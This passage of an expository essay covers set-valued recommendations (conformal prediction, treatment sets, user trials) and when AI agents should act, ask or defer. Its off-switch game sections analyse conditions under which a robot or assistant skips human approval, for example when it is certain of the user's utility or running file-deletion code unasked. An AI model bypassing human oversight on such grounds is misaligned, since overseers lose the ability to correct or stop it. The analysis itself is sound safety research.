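The *greatest lower bound* method starts with a confidence interval for each treatment's expected outcome in patients like this one. It keeps every treatment whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit of any treatment. This is nearly the same as interval dominance, but uses confidence limits instead of the lowest and highest weighted values.

For example, suppose the intervals for efficacy are 8.4 to 9.6 for a1, 7.9 to 9.1 for a5 and 4.3 to 5.5 for a3. The highest lower limit is 8.4, so a1 and a5 stay in the set and a3, with an upper limit of 5.5, drops out. If few patients had taken a3 and its interval were wider, from 1.2 to 8.6, it would stay as well.

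The set can miss the best treatment only if the highest lower limit is above the true value of the treatment it belongs to, or if the best treatment's upper limit is below that treatment's true value. If each error has a probability of at most 5%, the set contains a best treatment at least 90% of the time. The analyst may need to use separate data to select the treatment with the highest lower limit, because the highest of several noisy limits is likely to be too high.

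The second method uses *conformal prediction*, a general technique for turning a model's scores into sets that contain the right answer with a chosen frequency. It normally calibrates the scores on cases where the right answer is known. Medical records show how a patient did on the treatment she received, but not which treatment would have been best for her. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues therefore calibrate with guesses:

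1. Use one part of the records to train a program that guesses the best treatment for each patient.
2. Use a second part to predict outcomes. A treatment's score is the best predicted outcome among the other treatments minus its own predicted outcome.
3. In a third part, compute the score of each patient's guessed treatment, and find the threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
4. Offer a new patient every treatment whose score is at or below the threshold.

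If the predicted efficacies are 9 for a1, 8.5 for a5 and 4.9 for a3, their scores are −0.5, 0.5 and 4.1. With a threshold of 1, the patient can choose between a1 and a5.

The guesses can agree too closely with the predicted outcomes, even when both are wrong. The threshold is then too low, and the sets leave out the best treatment too often. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues therefore replace a share r of the guesses with random treatments, which should raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. They prove that a large enough r restores the 90% guarantee under certain assumptions. But how large r must be depends on the best treatments, which are unknown, so an analyst can't be sure that any particular r below 1 is enough.

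### What coverage promises

*Coverage* of 90% means the set has at least a 90% chance of containing an optimal treatment. A system that always offers every treatment has 100% coverage. Coverage doesn't limit how bad the other treatments in the set are, and it doesn't require the set to include every treatment that ties for best.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the optimal use of a conformal set is underdefined. If a user knows only that a set of three answers contains the right one 90% of the time, each answer could be right 30% of the time, or one could be right 88% of the time.

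The conformal guarantee is an average over all patients, so 90% coverage could mean 100% coverage for four-fifths of patients and 50% for the rest. The greatest lower bound method guarantees coverage for every type of patient, but only if its confidence limits are valid for each type.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested both methods on simulated patients with four possible treatments. For some patients, treatments 1 and 2 tied for best, while for the others treatment 3 was best.

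| Method | Average number offered | Coverage | Value, uniform choice | Value, past practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good single recommendation | 1 | 96% | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Conformal sets from the same program | 1.49 | 97% | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Greatest lower bound, linear model | 1.62 | 97% | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Greatest lower bound, regression forest | 2.64 | 100% | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Poor single recommendation | 1 | 35% | 1.08 | 1.08 |
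| Conformal sets from the same program | 3.45 | 100% | 1.24 | 1.50 |

The sets with 100% coverage were the least valuable because they included many inferior treatments. With a good underlying program, offering sets lost almost no value and showed ties that a single recommendation cannot show. For patients whose best treatments were 1 and 2, the conformal sets contained exactly those two in 70% of cases. The linear model did well partly because the simulation used a straight boundary between the two groups. In a second simulation with a more complicated pattern, its value under uniform choice was 1.91, compared with 2.52 for the best single recommendation.

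### Fertility and trauma records

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied the conformal method to 18,538 cycles of ovarian stimulation, the stage of in-vitro fertilization in which hormones make several egg-containing follicles grow. The program chose among six dose levels to maximize follicle yield. Most patients' sets contained several doses. When the researchers reduced r from 0.6 to 0, the sets lost the high doses but consistently kept the middle ones.

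A doctor can use this freedom to pursue a second goal, such as controlling the hormone estradiol. High levels of estradiol increase the risk of ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, a complication of the treatment. The researchers estimated that always picking the lowest dose in the set would control estradiol better than picking at random, with only a marginal loss of follicles. The estimate comes from past records, so it doesn't show which doses doctors would choose if they saw the sets.

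The trauma data covered 32,480 accident victims, with survival as the outcome and whether to give a massive blood transfusion as the decision. With only two options, a set either recommends one or leaves the decision to the doctor. All the methods had similar estimated values, close to that of the doctors' own decisions. The researchers selected the greatest lower bound method with a linear model, which kept both options for 15% of a further 6,679 patients. It recommended one option for the other 85%, but the results give little reason to think that following these recommendations would save more lives.

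### Uncertain outcomes are not uncertain weights

These sets reflect uncertainty about what treatments do, whereas the earlier sets derived from W, the feasible weights, reflect uncertainty about how much the patient cares about each result. Confusing the two can lead to bad advice even when every calculation is correct.

In the efficacy example, the greatest lower bound method kept a1 and a5. Both drugs have terrible side effects, though a clinician might assume that the set leaves room for the patient's preferences. If a larger trial narrows each interval to 0.2 either side of the estimate, a1's lower limit is 8.8 and a5's upper limit is 8.7, so only a1 remains. The recommendation now looks certain, although the trial provided no information about the patient's priorities. If her weight on freedom from side effects is 0.8, a1 is worth 2.6 to her and a2, which has mild side effects, is worth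 7.4.

The opposite mistake can occur when the set contains a1 and a2 because W is wide. A clinician who thinks there is too little evidence to choose between them may prescribe whichever is cheaper, which could leave this patient 4.8 points worse off. He may also wait for another trial, even though the patient could settle the matter by saying which drug she prefers. An adviser can reduce both risks by showing why each option is on the list, because "we have too little data to rule this out" calls for a different response from "this is best if you mainly want to avoid side effects".

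### Hints in a web-navigation game

Most experiments on narrowed choice give every participant the same goal. They can test whether choosing from a set helps people reach that goal, but not whether it helps them act on their own priorities.

Milani Fard and Pineau gave players ten clicks to find Wikipedia pages that contained a target word. After each click on a word, the program searched for that word together with a keyword from the current page, then opened one of the top eight results at random. To produce hints, the researchers sorted the pages into 20 topics and used 200,000 recorded moves to estimate which groups of keywords led to the target. The program highlighted words from a set-valued policy with a 10% tolerance. Players could ignore the highlights.

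The table shows the average number of pages found that contained the target, with the number of players in brackets. The computer's averages come from 1,000 runs.

| Target word | Computer alone | Players without hints | Players with hints | p-value for the effect of hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 (86) | 2.63 (86) | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 (67) | 5.61 (97) | 0.049 |
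| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 (98) | 4.39 (83) | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 (92) | 3.42 (123) | 0.46 |

Hints raised the averages for the first three words by 36%, 15% and 20%, and players with hints also beat the computer. For "animal", the difference was not significant. Milani Fard and Pineau attribute this to the computer model, which did much worse than unaided players on that word. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out a small benefit from hints.

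The evidence for "military" is weak, since a p-value of 0.049 is unremarkable when there are four tests. Milani Fard and Pineau also tried three other words but couldn't collect enough data on them. Because no group saw only the computer's best suggestion, the experiment doesn't show that a set works better than a single recommendation.

### Trials with machine-narrowed sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial that compared two kinds of set. The researchers assigned 450 people to one of three labelling tasks, with three groups of 50 for each task. One group got no help, one always saw the model's top three labels, and one saw conformal sets, which were smaller when the model was more confident. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set, so any advantage of the conformal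 sets had to come from their size and how it varied.

| Task | Possible labels | Average conformal set | Model alone: accuracy | p-value, conformal better than no help | p-value, conformal better than top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 20 | 1.68 | 83.3% | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| Emotions in online comments | 10 | 2.49 | 67.2% | Below 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Types of named entity | 10 | 1.82 | 91.1% | Below 0.0001 | 0.0008 |

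Conformal sets improved people's accuracy by 0.8 to 1 standard deviation compared with no help. People using the sets were more accurate than the model on the photographs, but so were people without help. On the other two tasks, people using the sets were less accurate than the model. In the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, 8 points below the model. Participants didn't see which label the model ranked first, so this isn't a fair test of everything the model could have contributed.

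Straitouri and colleagues tested a sequential task in their wildfire experiment, where 1,600 participants each played ten games with randomly assigned values of ε. When ε was 0, the AI agent nearly always made the choice, and when ε was 1, players could choose any burning tile. The researchers report ε but not the average number of tiles in the sets.

The score counts tiles lost to fire. If the 29.65% gain over unaided players and the 2.31% gain over the AI agent are reductions in those losses, the AI agent alone would lose about 28% fewer tiles than unaided players, and the players' choices within the sets would add only about two percentage points. That addition was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but it may be slightly too high because the researchers used the same games to find the best ε and to measure the gain.

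A designer who finds the best ε can't do worse on average than the person or the machine alone, because the two ends of the range reproduce those cases. Straitouri and colleagues' search method tests the midpoints of several intervals of ε, discards intervals whose results are far behind the best, splits the rest in half and repeats. It requires many games, so it is better suited to a task that many people repeat than to a treatment decision whose results take months to appear.

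### Deference, overload and order

People in Cresswell and colleagues' trial were free to choose a label outside the set. They knew how often the sets contained the right answer, and they chose from the sets at nearly the same rate. In the emotion task, the stated coverage was 92%, and people chose from within the set 92% of the time with conformal sets and 94% with fixed sets of three. But this match doesn't show that people went outside the set when it lacked the right answer. Since only 59.1% of answers were correct, at least a third of all answers were wrong labels chosen from within the set.

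People who defer to the model can also repeat its mistakes. On several kinds of object that the model recognized poorly, including batteries and blankets, people given its sets tended to do worse than people without help.

Requiring people to choose from the set can improve average results. In an image-labelling experiment, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) compared a strict system, which had this requirement, with a lenient one that added the option "Other". People did better under the strict system, which suggests that they often went outside the set when they shouldn't have, at least when the model was good enough to help. A strict system would be much riskier for a patient whose set of options was based only on efficacy.

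The evidence that large sets overload people is less clear. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with sets that averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. People were less accurate with larger sets, but unaided people also did worse on the same examples, so much of the effect comes from harder questions. Sets also didn't reliably save time. Conformal sets made people significantly faster than no help only in the named-entity task, and in the emotion task the unaided group was the fastest on average.

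Cresswell and colleagues did not test whether the order of options affects choices. The fire and web games can't show this either, because their options appeared at fixed places on a map or in a text. A clinician's screen has to list one drug first, and a user who trusts the system may assume it ranks the top item highest. Shuffling the list for each patient would keep any one drug from always having that advantage and let the hospital measure how much the order matters.

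## When an AI agent must act, ask or hand over the decision

An agent that books flights without showing anyone a list needs a rule for what to do when several options remain after screening. It can pick one arbitrarily, use a fallback rule such as minimax regret, ask a question, hand the decision to someone else, or take a step it can undo later. The right choice depends on how much the user could still lose, how much harm a delay would do, and whether anyone could reverse a mistake.

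| Next step | What the user could still lose | Cost of delay | Can anyone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick arbitrarily | Almost nothing, whichever option the agent picks | Any | Not necessary |
| Use a fallback rule | An acceptable amount | More than an answer would gain | Helpful but not necessary |
| Ask a question | Too much, but an answer would reduce it | Less than the answer would gain | Not easily |
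| Hand over the decision | Too much, and another person would probably do better | Low enough for that person to act in time | Not easily |
| Take a reversible step | Too much | High | Yes, cheaply and in time |

### Booking a flight

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight, and her earlier trips suggest that she values an hour of her time at between $20 and $60. Let v be that hourly value. A flight costs her its fare plus v times its length in hours, so W is the range of v.

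| Flight | Fare | Hours | Cost if v = 20 | Cost if v = 60 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $400 | 4 | $480 | $640 | $60 |
| Slower direct | $430 | 5 | $530 | $730 | $110 |
| Short stopover | $350 | 5.5 | $460 | $680 | $40 |
| Long stopover | $280 | 7 | $420 | $700 | $60 |

The agent can discard the slower direct flight because it also costs more than the other direct flight. The remaining three are undominated. An arbitrary pick among them could cost her $60, which is probably too much. It would be fine to pick arbitrarily between two flights that differ by a few dollars and a few minutes. If the agent can't reach her, it can book the short stopover and limit her loss to $40.

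If the agent can reach her, it could ask whether she prefers the direct flight or the long stopover. Either answer settles the choice. If every v in the range is equally likely, asking lowers her average cost from $560 to $545. If there is a 10% chance that all fares will rise by $100 before she replies, waiting costs $10 on average. In that case, if answering would take her less than about seven minutes, the agent should ask. If the chance is 20%, waiting costs $20 on average and the agent should book without asking.

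Holding both fares until she replies would avoid the risk. A hold is worth paying for if its price is below both $15 and the expected cost of waiting without one, ignoring the time she spends answering. A refundable ticket works similarly, but only if she looks at the booking before the refund period ends.

Unlike asking a question, handing over the decision means the agent gives up control. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent should hand over when its own expected loss exceeds the other decision-maker's expected loss plus the cost of involving them. High uncertainty alone is not enough, since the other person may be just as uncertain. At $40 an hour, it costs the traveller $10 if she needs 15 minutes to compare the flights herself, while a one-minute question costs less than a dollar. Handing over makes more sense if she knows something that fare and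 duration leave out, such as a meeting soon after landing.

The agent also has to remember its earlier choices. Suppose it books the long stopover, turning down a chance to save three hours for $120, and then pays $25 extra for a taxi that saves half an hour. It has refused to buy time at $40 an hour and then bought it at $50, so no single v makes both choices best.

### Why an optimizer might miss a hard choice

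Asking works for the flight because the traveller places a value on her time that the agent doesn't know. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang considers choices where no such value may exist. He calls a choice hard when the options are incommensurable. For example, one of Jean-Paul Sartre's students had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. The choice would have been hard even if he had known exactly how much good he would do in each case.

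The *small-improvement test* is the usual way to tell incommensurable options from equal ones. If two options are equal, slightly improving one makes it the better choice, as with the discount on Lisbon or Barcelona. Sartre's student might still prefer neither option after a slight improvement, in which case his options were not equal.

Kangyu Wang argues that agents designed as optimizers cannot recognize hard choices:

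1. An agent with several objectives either maximizes a weighted sum or computes the set of Pareto-optimal options.
2. A weighted sum always ranks two options or makes them equal, so it leaves no room for incommensurability.
3. A Pareto set can include easy choices as well as hard ones. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal. So can two bundles of fruit that a shopper values equally.
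4. No later step in the usual process recovers the difference.

He thinks this creates three problems for aligning AI with human values. The *blockage problem* is that designers can't specify exact weights for values such as efficiency and fairness if no exact weights are correct. This could be true even if all ethicists agreed, because they might agree that a choice is hard. The *untrustworthiness problem* is that people may hesitate to trust an agent that never finds a choice hard, just as we would distrust Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy. The *unreliability problem* is that an agent trained on records of people's choices can't reliably learn their values, because those records rarely show incommensurability.

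The second problem seems the weakest because, unlike the blockage and unreliability problems, it depends on how people feel about such agents, and the only support for it is a thought experiment. He himself notes that people have long accepted ordinary computer programs that can't recognize hard choices either.

The philosopher Ruth Chang recommends that a machine facing a hard choice stop and wait for a person. Kangyu Wang doubts that this works in general. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on one trip, and handing each to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could be dangerous. Algorithmic trading raises the same difficulty.

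But people can sometimes make the hard choice in advance. He describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers and recorded each rule's effect on deaths, regional inequality and transport distances. They identified the undominated rules and let policymakers choose among them. Once policymakers adopt a rule, it ranks the patients for each new liver without delay. People therefore still decide the trade-off, except in cases that nobody thought to simulate.

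His own proposal is an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights. If all the models give the same option the highest score, the agent prefers it. If they all score two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, the agent labels the choice as hard. He offers this as an idea for engineers to develop and has not tested it.

### Testing the claim with a set of weights

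Suppose W contains every w from 0.1 to 0.9, and two options score (100, 0) and (0, 1). The first has a weighted value of at least 10 and the second at most 0.9, so the first dominates. Pareto dominance would keep both, because the second option is better on the second feature. We can therefore use dominance over W to rule out a trivial trade-off like the piece of cake without fixing exact weights.

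Improving treatment a1 = (1, 9) slightly to (1.1, 9.1) raises its score at every weight, but neither the improved treatment nor a2 = (9, 1) dominates the other. At w = 0.9 the improved treatment scores 1.9 and a2 scores 8.2, while at w = 0.1 the improved treatment scores 8.3 and a2 scores 1.8. If a1 and a2 had been equal at every weight, the improved treatment would have dominated a2. Dominance over W therefore passes the small-improvement test.

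A large enough improvement does settle the choice. Adding 6.4 to both of a1's scores makes it dominate a2. If W ran only from 0.48 to 0.52, adding 0.32 would be enough.

This is very close to the ensemble proposal. Apart from ties, two reward models with w = 0.1 and w = 0.9 rank a pair of options the same way exactly when one option dominates the other over the whole interval. With three or more options, the two approaches can differ. A treatment scoring (5.5, 5.5) would be the best of three at w = 0.5, but neither model would rank it above both a1 and a2, so the ensemble would also need models with weights in the middle of the range.

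Optimizing agents can distinguish unresolved choices from trivial ones and from ties because the dominance test is itself an optimization problem. The argument still applies to the agents it describes, which maximize one weighted sum or stop at the Pareto set.

### Ignorance or incommensurability

The dominance test doesn't show why a choice is unresolved. *Robust optimization*, as Kangyu Wang describes it, assumes that a correct weight vector exists but the planner doesn't know it. In his own ensemble, several weightings are permissible and none is uniquely correct. The calculation is the same in both cases, but the agent should treat the user's answers differently.

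Suppose the patient finds a1 and a2 incommensurable and picks a1 by tossing a coin. An agent that assumes she has a true w concludes that w is at most 0.5 and removes a2 from every later list, even though she might have picked a2 the next day. To reduce this risk, the agent could let her answer "I can't say" and then ask again with a slightly improved a1. If she now prefers the improved a1, the original two were probably close to equal. If she still can't say, they may be incommensurable, or she may be unsure what matters to her. Kangyu Wang doubts that most people can reliably tell these apart, and acknowledges a minority view that all hard choices are cases of ignorance.

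Someone also has to set the limits of W. The choice between a1 and a2 is unresolved when w ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, but if the range is narrowed to 0.6 to 0.9, a2 dominates and the agent has no reason to ask. A developer can therefore reduce interruptions by narrowing W, and the patient may never learn that there was a choice. The same problem arises with the ensemble, because someone must decide which weightings are permissible.

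An agent may recognize a hard choice and still be unable to resolve it. Kangyu Wang takes resolving it to mean rethinking one's priorities and so coming to prefer one option, as Sartre's student might, and no known AI system changes its objectives in that way. He sees a possible benefit in agents that could, because we might then hold them accountable for their decisions, but such agents may also drift away from what their users want. Until that risk is better understood, the practical options are to pick arbitrarily, which suits the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, or to hand over the decision, which suits the choice between a1 and a2.

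### When uncertainty makes an agent defer

An agent will hand over a decision only if its design gives it a reason to. In an *assistance game*, the agent tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing exactly what it is, and treats her behaviour as evidence of what that reward is. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a simple case in which a robot can take an action worth U to a person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let her allow it or switch the robot off.

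If she always decides correctly, she allows the action only when U is positive. Proposing it is then worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off. Proposing is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The flight example has the same structure. Suppose the agent has provisionally chosen the long stopover and is considering switching to the direct flight. The switch saves three hours and costs $120, so U = 3v − 120, which ranges from −60 to 60. Switching and not switching are both worth $0 on average, while letting her decide is worth $15, the same amount the agent gained by asking.

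The advantage can disappear if the person makes mistakes. Suppose v is between $30 and $70 instead, with every value equally likely. Switching now gains $30 on average. Letting the traveller decide gains $33.75 if she is always right, but only $30 if she is wrong 10% of the time. If she is wrong more often, the agent does better by switching without her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best choice is

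σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how quickly this probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is less certain and when her decisions follow U more closely. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if her overrides were random. If the robot is certain of U, the first term is zero, so it defers only to someone who never makes a mistake. That can be sensible, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, but it is dangerous if the robot is wrong about U.

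Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions available. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

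Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, tested how a robot's method of learning affects whether it defers. They simulated 1,000 people with different utility functions and gave the robot 30 noisy preferences from each. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that also estimated their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they used rough approximations.

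They also show that if deferring carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of the person's utility never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. A person who values her supervisory role should therefore avoid penalizing the robot for contacting her.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that when incommensurability makes options incomparable, a person forced to choose between them may choose differently on different days, which looks to the robot like error. The robot then has less reason to defer to her on choices that she should make herself. They propose letting people keep several options when they answer. The robot learns several utility functions from these answers and uses choice rules equivalent to maximality or E-admissibility. This brings assistance games close to the methods for unknown weights, though the robot has to infer the features as well as their importance.

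Private information can stop an agent deferring even if the person never makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

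| User's system | Value of running code for version 1.0 | Value of running code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues show that allowing a few messages, or giving the person more information, can sometimes mean that the assistant defers less under the best policy.

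These examples involve a single decision, but assistance games can be much larger. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helped users in Minecraft when there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### Language-model agents

Kangyu Wang says his argument may not apply directly to language models. A model can call the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona hard and explain why, but he thinks it is predicting text rather than weighing real options. This distinction matters less to the traveller once an agent can buy the ticket, and the agent's designers still have to decide when it should stop and ask.

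*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple threshold. Its prompt has the agent rate from 0 to 1 how much the user's request leaves open, and requires it to ask for clarification if the score reaches a set level. A score of 0 means there is exactly one correct solution, and 0.5 means the agent would be guessing about at least one choice where the user probably has a preference. This single score doesn't measure how serious a wrong guess would be, so an unstated seat preference could trigger a question as easily as an unstated travel date.

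Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, take that cost into account. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several guesses at what the user wants and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the conversation.
2. The program estimates the average reward of acting now across these guesses.
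3. It simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates the reward of acting after each answer.
4. It asks only if the best question is worth more than acting now, after subtracting the cost to the user.

If the user can correct the agent afterwards, step 2 also counts the value of a likely correction, so the program can treat acting as reversible. On a set of ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions when users could correct its answers, and the total number of clarifying questions and corrections also fell. The total rose with the other methods tested on the same small model.

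A second test used cooking tasks in a simulated home, where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. An agent that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR.

The results also support judging a question by its effect on the decision. On the ambiguous questions, with GPT-5.4-mini and no chance of correction, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. More reasoning didn't replace calculating a question's effect. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised an ordinary agent's reasoning effort above its low setting, it asked for very few clarifications and its answers improved little.

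Language models simulated all the users in these tests, and real people may answer less clearly or lose patience. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and because it averages over its guesses, it gives no guarantee about the worst case. If none of the guesses is right, the program may calculate that asking isn't worthwhile.

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes a system that does consider bad outcomes. It draws possible value weights and events at random, simulates each policy many times, and admits a policy only if its rate of rule violations and its average loss in the worst cases are below set limits. It then compares the admitted policies by expected utility and can refer a decision to a person if the risk is too high. "Admissible" here means acceptable under an institution's risk limits, not undominated, so both a3 = (4.9, 4.9) and a4 = (4.6, 4.6), which a3 dominates, could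 pass.

These language-model methods and proposals use a single score, a weighted list of guesses, or random samples with risk limits. None of them defines a feasible weight set and removes options by dominance over it. An agent could combine the approaches by having a language model turn a remark such as "I'm not in a hurry" into a range for v, and having an ordinary solver screen the options over that range. The translation would be the weak point, because if the model took the remark to mean that an hour is worth at most $35, the long stopover would dominate the direct flight and the agent would book the stopover without asking.
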